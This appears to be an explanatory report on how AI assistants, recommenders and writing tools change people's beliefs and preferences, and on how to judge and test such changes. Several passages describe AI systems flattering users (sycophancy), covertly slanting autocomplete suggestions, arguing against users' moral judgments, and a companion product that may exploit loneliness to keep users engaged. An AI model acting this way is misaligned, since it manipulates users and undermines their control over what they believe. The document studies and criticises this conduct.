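# How AI changes the way people form beliefs and preferences: assessing it and governing it

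## How people come to believe and want things, and where AI enters

People form beliefs and preferences through experience, conversation, reading, argument, imitation and reflection, which together make up the formation process. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now part of this process. Recommender systems choose which posts and videos people see, chat assistants answer their questions, and writing tools draft their letters. Researchers in computer science, psychology, economics and political science study how this changes what people think and want. In *AI Epistemic Risks*, Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) name three main mechanisms of harm: persuasion, the handing over of mental work, and feedback between people and models. They also think AI could improve human reasoning in ways no earlier tool has, though not by default.

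AI assistants reach a very large number of people. OpenAI's ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Google counts a billion monthly users of its Gemini app, and Meta said in autumn 2025 that its assistant had also passed a billion, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*. Weekly and monthly figures are not directly comparable, and they cannot be added to get a total because many people use more than one assistant.

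### A harm with no bad output

In June 2025 an air-quality regulator in southern California received more than 20,000 comments opposing two clean-air rules. A political consultant with ties to the natural gas industry had organised them through CiviClick, a platform that generates comments with AI. When the regulator's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, most of those who replied said they had not sent comments. The regulator's board rejected the rules. *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026), a Los Angeles Times opinion article, describes these events and calls for prosecutors to investigate possible fraud and identity theft.

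This is an output-level harm, meaning that an investigator can trace it to particular items, here comments under the names of people who never wrote them. Better identity checks would stop much of it. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which those checks work. Every comment comes from a real citizen who meant to send it, and none is false or abusive, but most citizens now let an assistant do the writing. Officials have long treated coherence, polish, orderly argument and volume as rough signs of how much people know and care. In this example, those features no longer reflect effort or conviction, so officials can misread the public even though no individual comment is improper.

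AI has changed how officials come to believe that the public is angry, well informed or indifferent. Signalling theory, a branch of economics, explains why this process worked before. As *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) describes the theory, a signal is credible when it takes the sender some effort, which is why a handwritten apology convinces more than a text message. AI removes the effort of writing fluent prose, and with it this reason to find the prose credible.

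A similar effect has been measured in hiring. In April 2023 the labour platform Freelancer.com gave some of its members a button that wrote a cover letter to fit the job post. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied about five million letters for more than 100,000 jobs and scored each by how closely its keywords matched the post. After the launch, the correlation between a well-fitted letter and a callback from the employer fell by 51.8%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, since employers could not tell which letters had been written with it. Employers relied instead on workers' past ratings, which favours people already established on the platform. Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring or in wages. Even before the tool, more than three quarters of applications took under two minutes, according to Galdin and Silbert's *Making Talk Cheap*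 (2025), which uses data from the same platform. Letters that took longer in that period still tended to be stronger, whereas among letters written with the tool, those that took longer tended to be weaker.

How far this carries over to public comment depends on what officials read the comments for. In the United States, federal agencies must publish proposed rules, invite comments from anyone and answer the significant ones. Marcum and Paine (2026), who both handled such comments as federal officials, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the law requires agencies to weigh the substance of distinct arguments, but not the volume of comments. They add that the counts still serve as a gauge of public feeling. An agency looking for a technical objection therefore loses little when a machine has phrased it, but machine-phrased comments make it much harder to judge how strongly the public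 feels.

The substance of what people write may shift too. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments on federal rules and asked several AI models to comment on 558 of the same proceedings. The models matched the style of real comments much better than their content. Between 65 and 82% of the models' styles and ways of framing an argument had a human counterpart, compared with 18 to 30% of their claims. GPT-5 mini opposed a proposal outright in 5.1% of its claims, compared with 30.4% for people, and argued from personal experience in 0.8%, compared with 5.8% for people. These models are no longer the newest, and they wrote without a citizen telling them what to say, so the gap is probably smaller when someone with a firm view asks for help expressing it. The results do suggest that when a person brings no view of their own, an AI draft will tend to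 contain less outright opposition and less personal experience than comments written by people.

There is also a case for the tools, because writing that signalled effort also signalled schooling and the money to hire a lawyer. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that agencies themselves offer AI help so that lay people can find the parts of the record that concern them and put their knowledge in terms the agency has to address.

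### Where beliefs come from

People can check only a small part of what they believe. Most of it rests on testimony from teachers, friends, newspapers and experts, and on a sense of what other people think. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) uses a model from psychology in which a person's beliefs are linked to one another, to evidence, which includes testimony, and to perceived norms, meaning what the person thinks others expect or do. Some links are strong and others weak. A change in a central belief, such as which news sources are honest, changes many other beliefs, while a change in an isolated belief doesn't spread.

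Political scientists have studied for decades how much the media shape what people believe and want. Lazarsfeld's study of the 1940 US presidential election found that the media mostly strengthened people's existing attitudes, and that personal contacts influenced those attitudes more. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, who review this work, conclude that the media influence people less by converting them than by setting the agenda (which issues get attention) and by framing (what counts as the problem, and which remedies look reasonable). They also think that fears about filter bubbles, in which algorithms seal people off from opposing views, go beyond what the evidence supports. Research that looks only for conversions will therefore miss much of what a new medium does. Talking with an AI assistant, though, is in some respects more like talking with one of Lazarsfeld's personal contacts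 than like reading a newspaper.

### Why wants move as well

Beliefs can in principle be checked against facts. Preferences are harder to assess, because economists have traditionally taken them as given. They have assumed that a person has a ranking of the options and that choices reveal it. That assumption requires the ranking to stay the same no matter how the options are described or how the person is asked about them.

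People's preferences often change with the wording of a choice. In Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), 152 people had to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most people (72%) chose the certain option. But when the same programmes were described as 400 people dying for certain or a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, most people took the gamble.

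The way of asking matters even when the wording stays fixed. The psychologist Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, describes an experiment that he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, with two bets:

- an 11/12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1/12 chance to lose 24;
- a 2/12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10/12 chance to lose 5.

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average (11 − 2 for the safer bet, 158/12 − 50/12 for the long shot). When players had to pick one, they split about evenly. When they had to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had picked the safer one put a higher price on the long shot. Slovic argues that naming a price draws attention to the money one could win. Consistent with this, these reversals fell from 41% to 24% in a later study when the prizes were things like cinema passes and dinners. He concludes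 that people often construct a preference while answering, rather than recall one they already had.

Two economists, Grether and Plott, set out to make the effect disappear by improving the incentives and ruling out thirteen possible flaws, but the effect persisted. Later experiments did remove it, in markets where people decided repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency. So the way preferences are constructed should matter most where people decide rarely and nothing corrects them, which describes political judgement better than grocery shopping.

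A preference that someone forms to answer one question may not last. In *Endogenous Preferences*, the economist Bowles (1998) examines preferences that do. "Endogenous" means that they arise partly from the institutions people live under, such as markets, firms and schools. In his account, people acquire most of their preferences as they acquire an accent, through exposure and conformity, and often without intending to. He cites an experiment by Breer and Locke in which less than four hours of assigned tasks changed people's attitudes on subjects the tasks didn't involve, including family. Bowles acknowledges that few of the effects he lists have enough evidence to convince a determined sceptic.

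He also offers a way to tell a changed preference from a response to an incentive. A changed preference stays with the person where the institution is absent, but an incentive changes behaviour only while it is in force. Suppose an employee sends polite emails because her office software suggests polite phrases. Her behaviour has changed, but her preferences have changed too if she starts to find her brother's blunt messages rude.

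A preference ranks options in a particular situation, while a value is a lasting principle that guides many preferences. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review research on both and find that wants of every kind change, from momentary urges that vary with hunger to values that differ between generations depending on how secure life was in childhood. They also note that schools and public-health campaigns deliberately shape preferences, with wide approval. An objection to an influence therefore can't rest only on the fact that it changes preferences, and needs a standard for telling good influence from bad.

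### Where the systems come in

A recommender system chooses what to show each user by predicting which items that person is likely to click, watch or reply to, and putting the highest-scoring ones at the top. This affects what evidence people see and their impression of what everyone else thinks. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite a large randomised experiment on Twitter in which personalised ranking amplified political content unevenly across the political spectrum. *Role Reversals*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes the anthropologist Nick Seaver, who calls such algorithms "active participants" in the making of taste.

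An AI assistant that answers questions and gives advice is built on a language model, a program that has learned from many books, articles and web pages to predict how a text continues. Given a question, it produces a likely answer piece by piece. After learning only to predict text, the model will imitate almost any kind of writing, so developers train it further. In preference training, people compare or rate its answers, and a second model typically learns to predict those judgments. The developers then adjust the language model until its answers score well.

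Most everyday questions have no answer key, so the score reflects how helpful an answer seems to the person rating it. One known result is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. OpenAI withdrew a version of its GPT-4o model because of this in April 2025. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues consider the withdrawal a partial fix, because the training incentive remains.

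Assistants also differ from a newspaper in ways that can affect what people believe. They respond to the particular doubt a person raises, and they do so in private, where no rival can object to a slanted account. Some now remember earlier conversations. OpenAI's "dots", agents introduced in September 2026, draw on past chats to recall what a user prefers, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026). They also act without a prompt. Mediasat describes them monitoring a user's email and calendar and flagging changes the user may have missed, so they select information for the user as well as answer questions.

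A writing tool supplies the words, the order of the reasons and the tone, often for a view the person may already hold. Some of this also spreads into speech. According to Communications of the ACM, researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development compared 740,000 hours of recorded talk from before and after ChatGPT's release and found speakers using more of the words that language models overuse, such as "delve". Whether opinions spread as easily as vocabulary is a separate question, as is what happens when models later learn from the people they have influenced.

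### One question about parking

Suppose Joan's town council wants to charge for parking around the railway station. She asks an AI assistant whether the charge is justified. It accurately tells her that charges tend to reduce congestion, that two similar towns have tried them, and that the money could pay for buses. It doesn't mention the hospital staff who drive in because no train runs at five in the morning, and Joan had not asked about them.

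Guingrich and colleagues sort the consequences of such an exchange into three orders. A first-order effect is a change in one belief. Joan now thinks the charge is justified, and she feels better informed. A second-order effect is a change in how she acts and justifies herself. At a residents' meeting she argues for the charge as a cure for congestion, and when a neighbour challenges her she gives the assistant's reasons. A third-order effect becomes lasting or spreads through a group. Some months later Joan treats a proposed bus lane as a question about congestion too. Several neighbours have consulted the same assistant and talk the same way, and the residents no longer discuss who bears the cost, even though a reviewer would find no errors in the assistant's original answer.

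Whether Joan has done anything unwise depends on how she used the answer. Guingrich and colleagues use the term "belief offloading" only when a person's belief depends on what the system produced and the person goes on to reason or act from it. In the fully developed form, the belief also persists. If Joan had asked for the arguments on both sides and then made up her own mind, they would call it delegation, which leaves her in charge of what she believes. The chat transcript could look much the same either way. Their scheme is conceptual and doesn't estimate how many people get from the first order to the third. They list as an open question which signs would predict that progression.

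A better belief can also spread through these three steps. If the answer had mentioned the hospital staff, Joan might have gone to the meeting with an objection nobody else there had thought of, and the town could have come to agree that night workers should be exempt.

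## Deciding which changes count as harm

A change in someone's beliefs or preferences is not harmful in itself, so an assessor needs a standard for judging it. The assessor should choose that standard before seeing the data, because almost any change looks bad under some standard.

Two invented users show how much depends on the choice. Martin believes that a film studio staged the moon landings. Over three evenings he puts his best arguments to an AI assistant, which answers each with evidence, and he gives up the theory. He also stops visiting the online forum where he had discussed it for years. Ruth, a nurse, moves to night shifts and begins telling an assistant about her day. It is patient, keeps a record of earlier conversations, and is available at four in the morning. A year later she would rather talk to it than to her friends, and she sees them two evenings a month instead of eight.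 She says she is happier, and the assistant has told her nothing false.

### Five standards

Writers on this subject draw on at least five standards:

- Accuracy. A change of belief is harmful if it moves the person further from what the evidence supports. This covers beliefs only.
- Fidelity to earlier preferences. A change is harmful if the person ends up worse off by the preferences they had before it.
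- Reflective endorsement. A change is harmful if the person disapproves of it once they know how it came about and have had time to think.
- Legitimacy of the process. A change is harmful if the person could not steer or stop the process that produced it.
- Capacity to revise. A change is harmful if it leaves the person less able to change course later, whatever they think of it now.

| Standard | Martin | Ruth |
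|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Improvement | No verdict on the preference itself |
| Earlier preferences | Depends on whether he cared more about the truth or about the forum | Harm, because she used to put her friends first |
| Endorsement | No harm, because he is glad | No harm, because she is glad |
| Legitimacy | No harm, because he raised the subject, saw the reasons and could stop | Unclear, because she could stop but the product may exploit her loneliness |
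| Capacity to revise | No harm, unless he now takes every such question to the assistant | Probable harm, because lapsed friendships are hard to restart |

Martin's change passes most of the standards, while Ruth's passes some and fails others. An assessor who asks Ruth whether she is satisfied will report a success. Another who compares her answers with last year's will report harm, and both will have described her correctly. Vague wording can hide the choice of standard. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which classifies real conversations with assistants, counts a change in moral judgment as a distortion if it does not reflect the user's "authentic values". For Ruth, those could be the values she had last year or the ones she has now.

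Accuracy is the easiest of the five to apply, but a belief can be accurate even when the process that produced it was bad. If the assistant had invented a confession by a NASA engineer, Martin would have reached a true belief on false grounds. An assessor can partly fix this by scoring his reasons as well as his conclusion. An assessor can also check the accuracy of some of the beliefs behind a preference. If Ruth avoids her friends because she thinks they find her dull, and they do not, she has made a factual mistake. Kanwal and Tran apply their version only to factual errors, not moral disagreements, and advise caution where the evidence is weak.

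### When earlier preferences are a poor guide

Ruth's preferences from last year have a history too, even though judging her change by them seems to respect her. Elster's *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter of a book first published in 1983, begins with the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If the only aim is to satisfy preferences, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, since he no longer wants them. But he stopped wanting them because he could not have them, which Elster calls an adaptive preference. The preface to the book, also called *Sour Grapes*, points out that if people adapted fully to whatever they had, they would always be satisfied, so a theory based on satisfying preferences would give no guidance.

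Either Ruth's old preference for her friends or her new preference for the assistant could be an adaptation to her circumstances. She may have put up with friends who belittled her because the town offered no others, in which case her old preference is a poor measure of what is good for her. Or her friends may have stopped ringing once she worked nights, and she then decided that their company had always been tiresome, which would make her new preference the sour-grapes one.

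Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing. Someone who takes up swimming after a knee injury stops her from running may, without fooling herself, come to like swimming more than running. So before dismissing a preference, an assessor has to know how it came to fit the person's circumstances, not just that it does.

Another difficulty is that people's values change as they grow. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) lists ageing, serious illness, parenthood and joining the police among the ordinary causes. He objects to theories of choice that require people to keep to the plan they liked best at the start, because these let the "dead hand of the past" rule later decisions. The same objection applies to a standard that always favours the earlier self's values.

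Earlier preferences are also hard to measure. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a study of shifting moral preferences, raises the possibility that some gradual shifts are part of working out what one thinks, in which case the later answers would be better formed. This fits Slovic's finding that people often construct a preference while answering. An assessor who relies on earlier preferences should measure them more than once before people start using the system, or ordinary wavering will look like an effect of AI.

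### When the influence produces its own approval

Reflective endorsement avoids tying people to their past. Its best-known form comes from work on nudges, which change how a choice is presented but leave every option open. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed judging a nudge by whether it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein's *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017) describes three kinds of situation. In the first, people already know what they want and the nudge helps them get it. In the second, they lack self-control and the nudge helps them stick to their aims. In the third, the nudge helps create the preference by which people later judge it, or they would have been content with more than one outcome. The test works well for the first two kinds but gives no unique answer for the third. A reminder to ring a friend on her day off would have helped Ruth do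 something she already wanted to do. Her new preference for the assistant belongs to the third kind.

Pettigrew gives an example in which this test goes badly wrong. A man is firmly against adopting a child, and his government pushes him into it with subliminal messages and emotional blackmail. He comes to love the child. When the government reveals its methods, he says he is glad, because otherwise he would never have had this child. The government passes the test with a method that almost anyone would condemn, because telling people how someone influenced them does not restore the judgment they had before.

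Asking about deeper commitments doesn't solve the problem either. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman describes a wife whose upbringing taught her to want to be obedient. She does not want to wash the dishes, but she also wishes she didn't have such disobedient wants. A theory that gives authority to her higher-order wishes implies that she ought to suppress her reluctance. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) uses the case to argue that a person's approval of a preference may itself come from the influence under examination.

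The philosopher L. A. Paul gives a further reason to doubt a changed person's approval. Her *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (2019) defines a transformative experience as one that people cannot know from description and that changes what they care about most. Her example is an offer to become a vampire. Your friends who have accepted are delighted and assure you that you will be too, but you cannot know what the life is like, and the bite may have altered their desires. You cannot compare the two lives until after the change, when you would be judging them with new preferences. *As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) concludes that the test has no single answer for such decisions, since people might be happy either way.

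Ruth is better placed than someone facing Dracula, because she has had both kinds of company. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Elizabeth Harman makes a similar point about parenthood, Paul's main real-life example. She argues that caring for a much younger sibling teaches a person something of what it is like to be a parent. Paul answers that parenthood would then not be transformative for that person. But Ruth's present tastes affect how she now remembers her friends. Her change was also gradual, as in Paul's example of love, where no single coffee or dinner transforms anyone. Ruth never sat down and weighed the two ways of living.

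Pettigrew's own proposal is to give weight to both selves. He treats a person as a series of selves and averages how much each of them values an outcome. Suppose that last year Ruth would have given a life centred on her friends 8 points and a life centred on the assistant 3, and that she would now give them 4 and 7. If w is the weight on the earlier Ruth, and 1 − w the weight on the present one, the totals are:

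- friends: 8w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 4w
- assistant: 3w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − 4w

The friends score higher whenever w, the weight on last year's Ruth, is above 3/8. With equal weights the change is a loss (6 points for the friends against 5), and with w at 0.3 it is a gain (5.2 against 5.8). The calculation makes the disagreement explicit, but it doesn't determine what w should be. Paul objects that the method treats one's future self as if she were another person. The method also assumes that 7 points from the present Ruth mean the same as 7 points from last year's, which is hard to check.

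Users' disapproval of a change is stronger evidence that it was harmful than their approval is that it was harmless. An influence that changes what people want tends to leave them content with the result, so users who regret it anyway deserve particular attention from assessors.

### Fair and unfair ways of changing someone

Judging the process of change avoids having to rank the old preferences against the new ones. The researcher Nora Ammann develops this idea in a series of essays on AI and value change, which begins from the claim that human values are malleable (Ammann 2023, *1. Premise one*). In a later essay, *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, she counts a change as illegitimate when something significantly impedes a person's ability to determine the change for themselves and to correct its course. Her main example is the recommender system.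 Users take no meaningful part in deciding how it will change their tastes, and the ranking can exploit what grips them in the moment, whether or not it fits their values. She also imagines an assistant that predicts its user's wishes and, without anyone intending it, improves its score by narrowing them, until someone who used to try new dishes always asks for a burger and fries.

A researcher replying to the essay points out that most recommenders are optimized only for the next click, which can make people less predictable. Ammann largely accepts this and attributes part of the pressure to the economic setting in which firms use recommenders. A harder problem, raised in the same reply, is that even a benevolent company could not simply train a system to avoid illegitimate changes, because nobody has specified exactly which changes those are.

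Ammann's criterion handles clear cases well, such as Martin's. He chose the subject, read the arguments and could have closed the window. Ruth could have closed it too, but if the company times its messages for the hours when she is loneliest, she is less free to stop. How much less depends on what counts as impeding her, and an assessor who already disapproves of AI companions will readily find impediments. Colburn finds a similar circularity in Elster, who treats autonomy as whatever remains after removing the bad ways of forming a preference, and so cannot explain why those ways are bad.

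Colburn's alternative does not assume in advance which influences are harmful. He calls an influence covert if it explains a person's preference only as long as the person does not know about it. Suppose a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, and the audience leaves wanting some. They think they want it because ice cream is good. Once they learn about the frames, they either stop wanting ice cream or find another reason to want it, so the frames no longer explain their preference. An influence is not covert merely because people are unaware of it. People get hungry or sleepy without choosing to, and learning the cause does not weaken those desires.

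Martin's assistant passes this test because it influenced him by showing him its reasons. In Ruth's case, we would have to find out why she keeps coming back. Suppose she thinks she returns for good advice, but according to the logs she returns mostly after praise. The influence is covert if the praise brings her back only while she takes it for an honest opinion, but not if she knows that the assistant praises everyone and she enjoys the praise anyway.

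Asking Ruth whether she still likes the assistant after telling her what happened would not settle the matter, because people can find new reasons to keep a desire that was planted in them. A more informative test would be to tell a random half of new users at the start how the product encourages them to return, and then see whether fewer of them come to prefer it than in the other half. A large difference would suggest that the influence depends on concealment, although the warning might also put some people off for other reasons. Colburn proposes that people decide for themselves only if they are free from covert influence, and leaves open whether that is sufficient. Coercion needs a separate check, because a threat can be made openly.

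### Keeping a way back

An assessor who cannot tell which of Ruth's preferences deserves more weight can still ask whether she is able to go back. Kanwal and Tran turn this into a rule for AI systems, which is that the less certain a system is about what a person wants, the more it should favour actions that keep the person's options open.

Counting the options a person still has is not enough to decide whether a change harmed them. The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* discusses Sunstein's idea of a "choice engine", an AI system that corrects for a person's biases and steers them towards what they would choose if they were thinking clearly. It removes no options, but it is so convenient and so often right that people stop wanting to overrule it. They would probably endorse the arrangement, even though their ability to manage without it could decline. Ruth can delete the app, but it matters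 more whether anyone would answer if she rang.

A standard based on people's capacity to revise their beliefs and preferences could count ordinary commitments as harm. Having a child closes off many other lives, but few people regard that as harm. People also restrict themselves on purpose, like Pettigrew's user who installs an app that ends his social media sessions after five minutes. He can't continue when he wants to, but he has more control over his life as a whole. The standard could exempt restrictions that people knowingly choose for themselves, but it would then need an account of what counts as a free choice. The capacity to revise therefore cannot replace a test of the process that changed a person's beliefs or preferences.

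### Choosing a baseline

Under each of these standards, the size of an effect depends on what the assessor compares it with. Ruth used to see her friends eight evenings a month and now sees them two. Suppose similar nurses who also moved to night shifts but do not use an assistant see their friends three evenings a month. Then the assistant accounts for about one of the six lost evenings, and the shifts account for the other five.

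There is no influence-free baseline for comparison. Without the assistant, Martin would have spent those three evenings on a forum full of people who share his theory, and Ruth might have watched television. Even a refusal to discuss the moon landings would have affected Martin, perhaps by confirming his suspicions. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) adds that human values were never a fixed point of reference, and that an AI-free sample of human behaviour may no longer exist. The paper is discussing the data used to train models, but the point also applies to control groups, because people who never use an assistant still talk to people who do.

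The researcher who replied to Ammann proposes judging an AI system's actions by the values the person would have had without them. This prevents a system from changing people into its own supporters. The researcher acknowledges that it may also rule out good changes that only the system would have brought about. For example, if Martin had never used the assistant, he would still believe in the film studio, and might regard the Martin who had used the assistant as a dupe.

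Kanwal and Tran think the right baseline varies with the setting, and they suggest a human tutor as the baseline for a teaching system. They warn that a baseline of no intervention suits efforts to limit manipulation, but not cases where a person is already on a harmful course, such as addiction. The choice of baseline can decide the result of an assessment, since an AI confidant may look good compared with being alone at home but poor compared with a weekly call from a sister. The most useful baseline is usually what the users would otherwise have done, and an assessor who prefers an ideal alternative should give a reason.

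### Whether deception and coercion are enough

A sceptic can accept everything so far and still think that no new category of harm is needed. Existing concepts of wrongful influence already include deception, which means causing a false belief by lying or misleading, and coercion, which means using force or threats to leave someone no reasonable alternative. Courts have long experience with both. On this view, nobody wronged Martin, and whether anyone wronged Ruth depends on ordinary facts, such as whether the product claimed to miss her, whether the company hid that it earns more the longer she talks, and whether it made leaving difficult. If none of these things happened, she has found company that she likes, and other people's regret about her choice is not evidence that she was harmed. A broader category would let officials or companies judge people's tastes, and it could include a religious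 conversion or a powerful novel as easily as a chatbot.

Much of this is right. Deception also includes more than lies, because a true but selective answer can mislead. But deception and coercion don't cover every case. Subliminal pictures of ice cream contain no lie or threat, and nobody deceived or coerced the fox. Both concepts also require a wrongdoer, whereas Ammann's burger-and-fries assistant could narrow a person's tastes as a by-product of how it works. Some people object to open persuasion too. In the survey *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that promotes a position and tries to influence users, mainly because they wanted to decide for themselves or feared bias. Their objection doesn't prove that such influence is harmful, but it does show that people are bothered by more than false statements.

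The sceptic's case is strongest when the aim is to blame or punish someone, because people need to know in advance what they may not do. It is weaker when a developer is deciding whether to redesign a product, because the developer can act on a troubling pattern without accusing anyone. An assessor should therefore look for deception and coercion first, and use the wider standards for cases like Ruth's, which involve neither.

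### Stating the standard in advance

Before collecting data, an assessor can write a single page that settles the following:

1. Name the change, and say whether it concerns a belief, a preference or a value.
2. Say how the study will check for deception and coercion.
3. Choose one main standard, and say who applies it, when, and what that person will know by then.
4. Name the baseline and the people or records that will represent it.
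5. Fix the smallest change that matters, and say which results would count as a benefit or as no effect.
6. Say what the report will conclude if another standard gives a different verdict.

For Ruth's assistant, the main standard on the page might be the capacity to revise. The company would offer the product to a random half of a group of nurses starting night shifts, and to the rest a year later. The change would count as harm if, after twelve months, the first half saw their friends at least one evening a month less than the others and had fewer people they could ring in a crisis. A rise in both would count as a benefit. The assessor would also explain to the first half how the product encourages them to return, and ask whether they approve of the change in their habits. If they had lost friends and approved, the report would give both findings without treating the approval as cancelling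 the loss.

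## Testing whether AI use changes one person's beliefs and values

The trial proposed for Ruth's assistant has to assign the product to nurses at random, because people who choose to confide in an AI system differ from people who don't. Some who confide in one were already losing touch with their friends before they started. A year-long trial like this is expensive, and most experiments so far consist of a single online session. An assessor can still learn a good deal from these short experiments if the design fits the question.

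### What the comparison group does

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested whether learning about history from a chatbot instead of Wikipedia affects people's political opinions. They had 1,912 people in the United States read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and about student protests in 1968 that led to ethnic studies departments. Some read text from Wikipedia. Others read a summary by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which the researchers had told to write as a historian and teacher. All the summaries were factually accurate. Readers then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The Wikipedia readers averaged 3.47 and the GPT-4o readers 3.57.

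Researchers usually express such a gap as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. Here d is 0.14. If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen GPT-4o reader will be more liberal than a randomly chosen reader from the other group about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the summaries made no difference.

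Nobody asked GPT-4o to slant its text, so this is an effect of latent bias. But the slant is measured relative to Wikipedia, so the experiment doesn't show which text is fairer. A third group that read nothing would have shown whether Wikipedia also changed readers' views.

The result is also fragile. GPT-4o's default summaries had no significant effect when liberals, moderates and conservatives were analysed separately. Small groups make small effects hard to detect, but a further analysis by Shu and colleagues found moderate evidence against an effect in any of the three groups, which is hard to reconcile with an effect in all of them together. As a rule of thumb, a study comparing two groups needs about 16/d² people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d. It needs 64 people per group for a d of 0.5, but more than 800 for a d of 0.14. Shu and colleagues divided their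 readers among four kinds of summary, so fewer than 500 people read each kind if the groups were about equal.

For Ruth, the natural comparison is talking with a person instead of an AI. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which 944 people recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with a chatbot or a human stranger. Each participant was then randomly assigned to talk with one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked with the AI wanted an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked with a person.

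About 68% of the people who got the chatbot had already chosen one before the conversation, and as a group they barely changed. Among those who got a person, the share wanting an AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%. Most of the gap between the groups therefore comes from people who warmed to strangers after talking with one, and who found them less judgmental than they had expected. Without the question asked beforehand, it would look as if five minutes with a chatbot creates a taste for chatbots.

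### A default model or a slanted one

An experimenter can test a model as users find it or instruct it to favour one side. Testing the default model estimates the effect of ordinary use, while testing a slanted one shows what a company or government could do if it tried. Shu and colleagues tested both. When they prompted GPT-4o to write from a liberal point of view, its readers averaged 3.67, an effect twice as large as the default model's. A conservative prompt brought the average down to 3.36, mainly by moving readers who were already conservative.

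Most research on writing assistants uses slanted ones. It began with Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, who asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Two thirds of them had an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Without telling them, the researchers had set it to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Of the full sentences it suggested, 86% supported the intended side. In a survey afterwards, 45% of the people with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone (d = 0.22). The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction.

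Williams-Ceci and colleagues published a larger experiment of the same kind in *Science Advances* in 2026, with more than 2,500 people and topics such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw slanted suggestions moved almost half a point towards the tool's position on a five-point scale, including those who accepted none of them. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that writing with the tool moved people more than reading similar arguments as fixed text, so the arguments alone don't explain the whole effect.

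An AI writing assistant can influence even people who reject its suggestions. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people while showing them a replay of their own writing session, and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. Instead of asking themselves what they thought, writers tended to ask whether they agreed with the suggestion. One had planned to write mostly about the good side of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another disliked the assistant's cheerful tone and wrote a rebuttal of its points, so its suggestions still determined what the essay was about. In the logs, topics the assistant suggested turned up more often in the finished essays, even after the researchers allowed for text people had accepted directly. This resembles the agenda-setting that political scientists found in the mass media, except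 that it happens while a person is working out what to say.

### What the first answer can and cannot do

Jakesch and colleagues waited until after the writing task to ask participants what they had thought before it, because stating a view can make people defend it. The assistant had shifted those answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation. An assessor who wants to judge Ruth by her earlier preferences therefore can't rely on her memory of them.

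Asking people for their view before they use AI creates a different problem when their answer determines what happens next. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong for *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. Each participant rated how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promoted a relative who did her job badly. After each rating, the participant chatted with an AI system for five minutes and then rated the act again. The chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the rating in four of these chats, and talked about something neutral, such as cats and dogs, in the other four. Two weeks later, 47 participants rated all the acts once more.

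The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. The average rating for acts that people had judged harshly fell from 7.48 to 6.98 after the chat, and was 6.81 two weeks later. The average for acts that they had judged mildly rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67, although only 26 people contributed to those figures. The average for the acts in the neutral chats hardly changed.

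Regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high or low measurement to be followed by a more ordinary one, would also produce these movements. Suppose a participant's settled view of some act is a 5, but on any given day she answers 4 or 6 with equal chance. If she says 6, the chatbot argues for leniency, and if she says 4, it argues for strictness. In both cases her next answer will be 5 on average even if she ignores the chatbot, so it will appear to have persuaded her.

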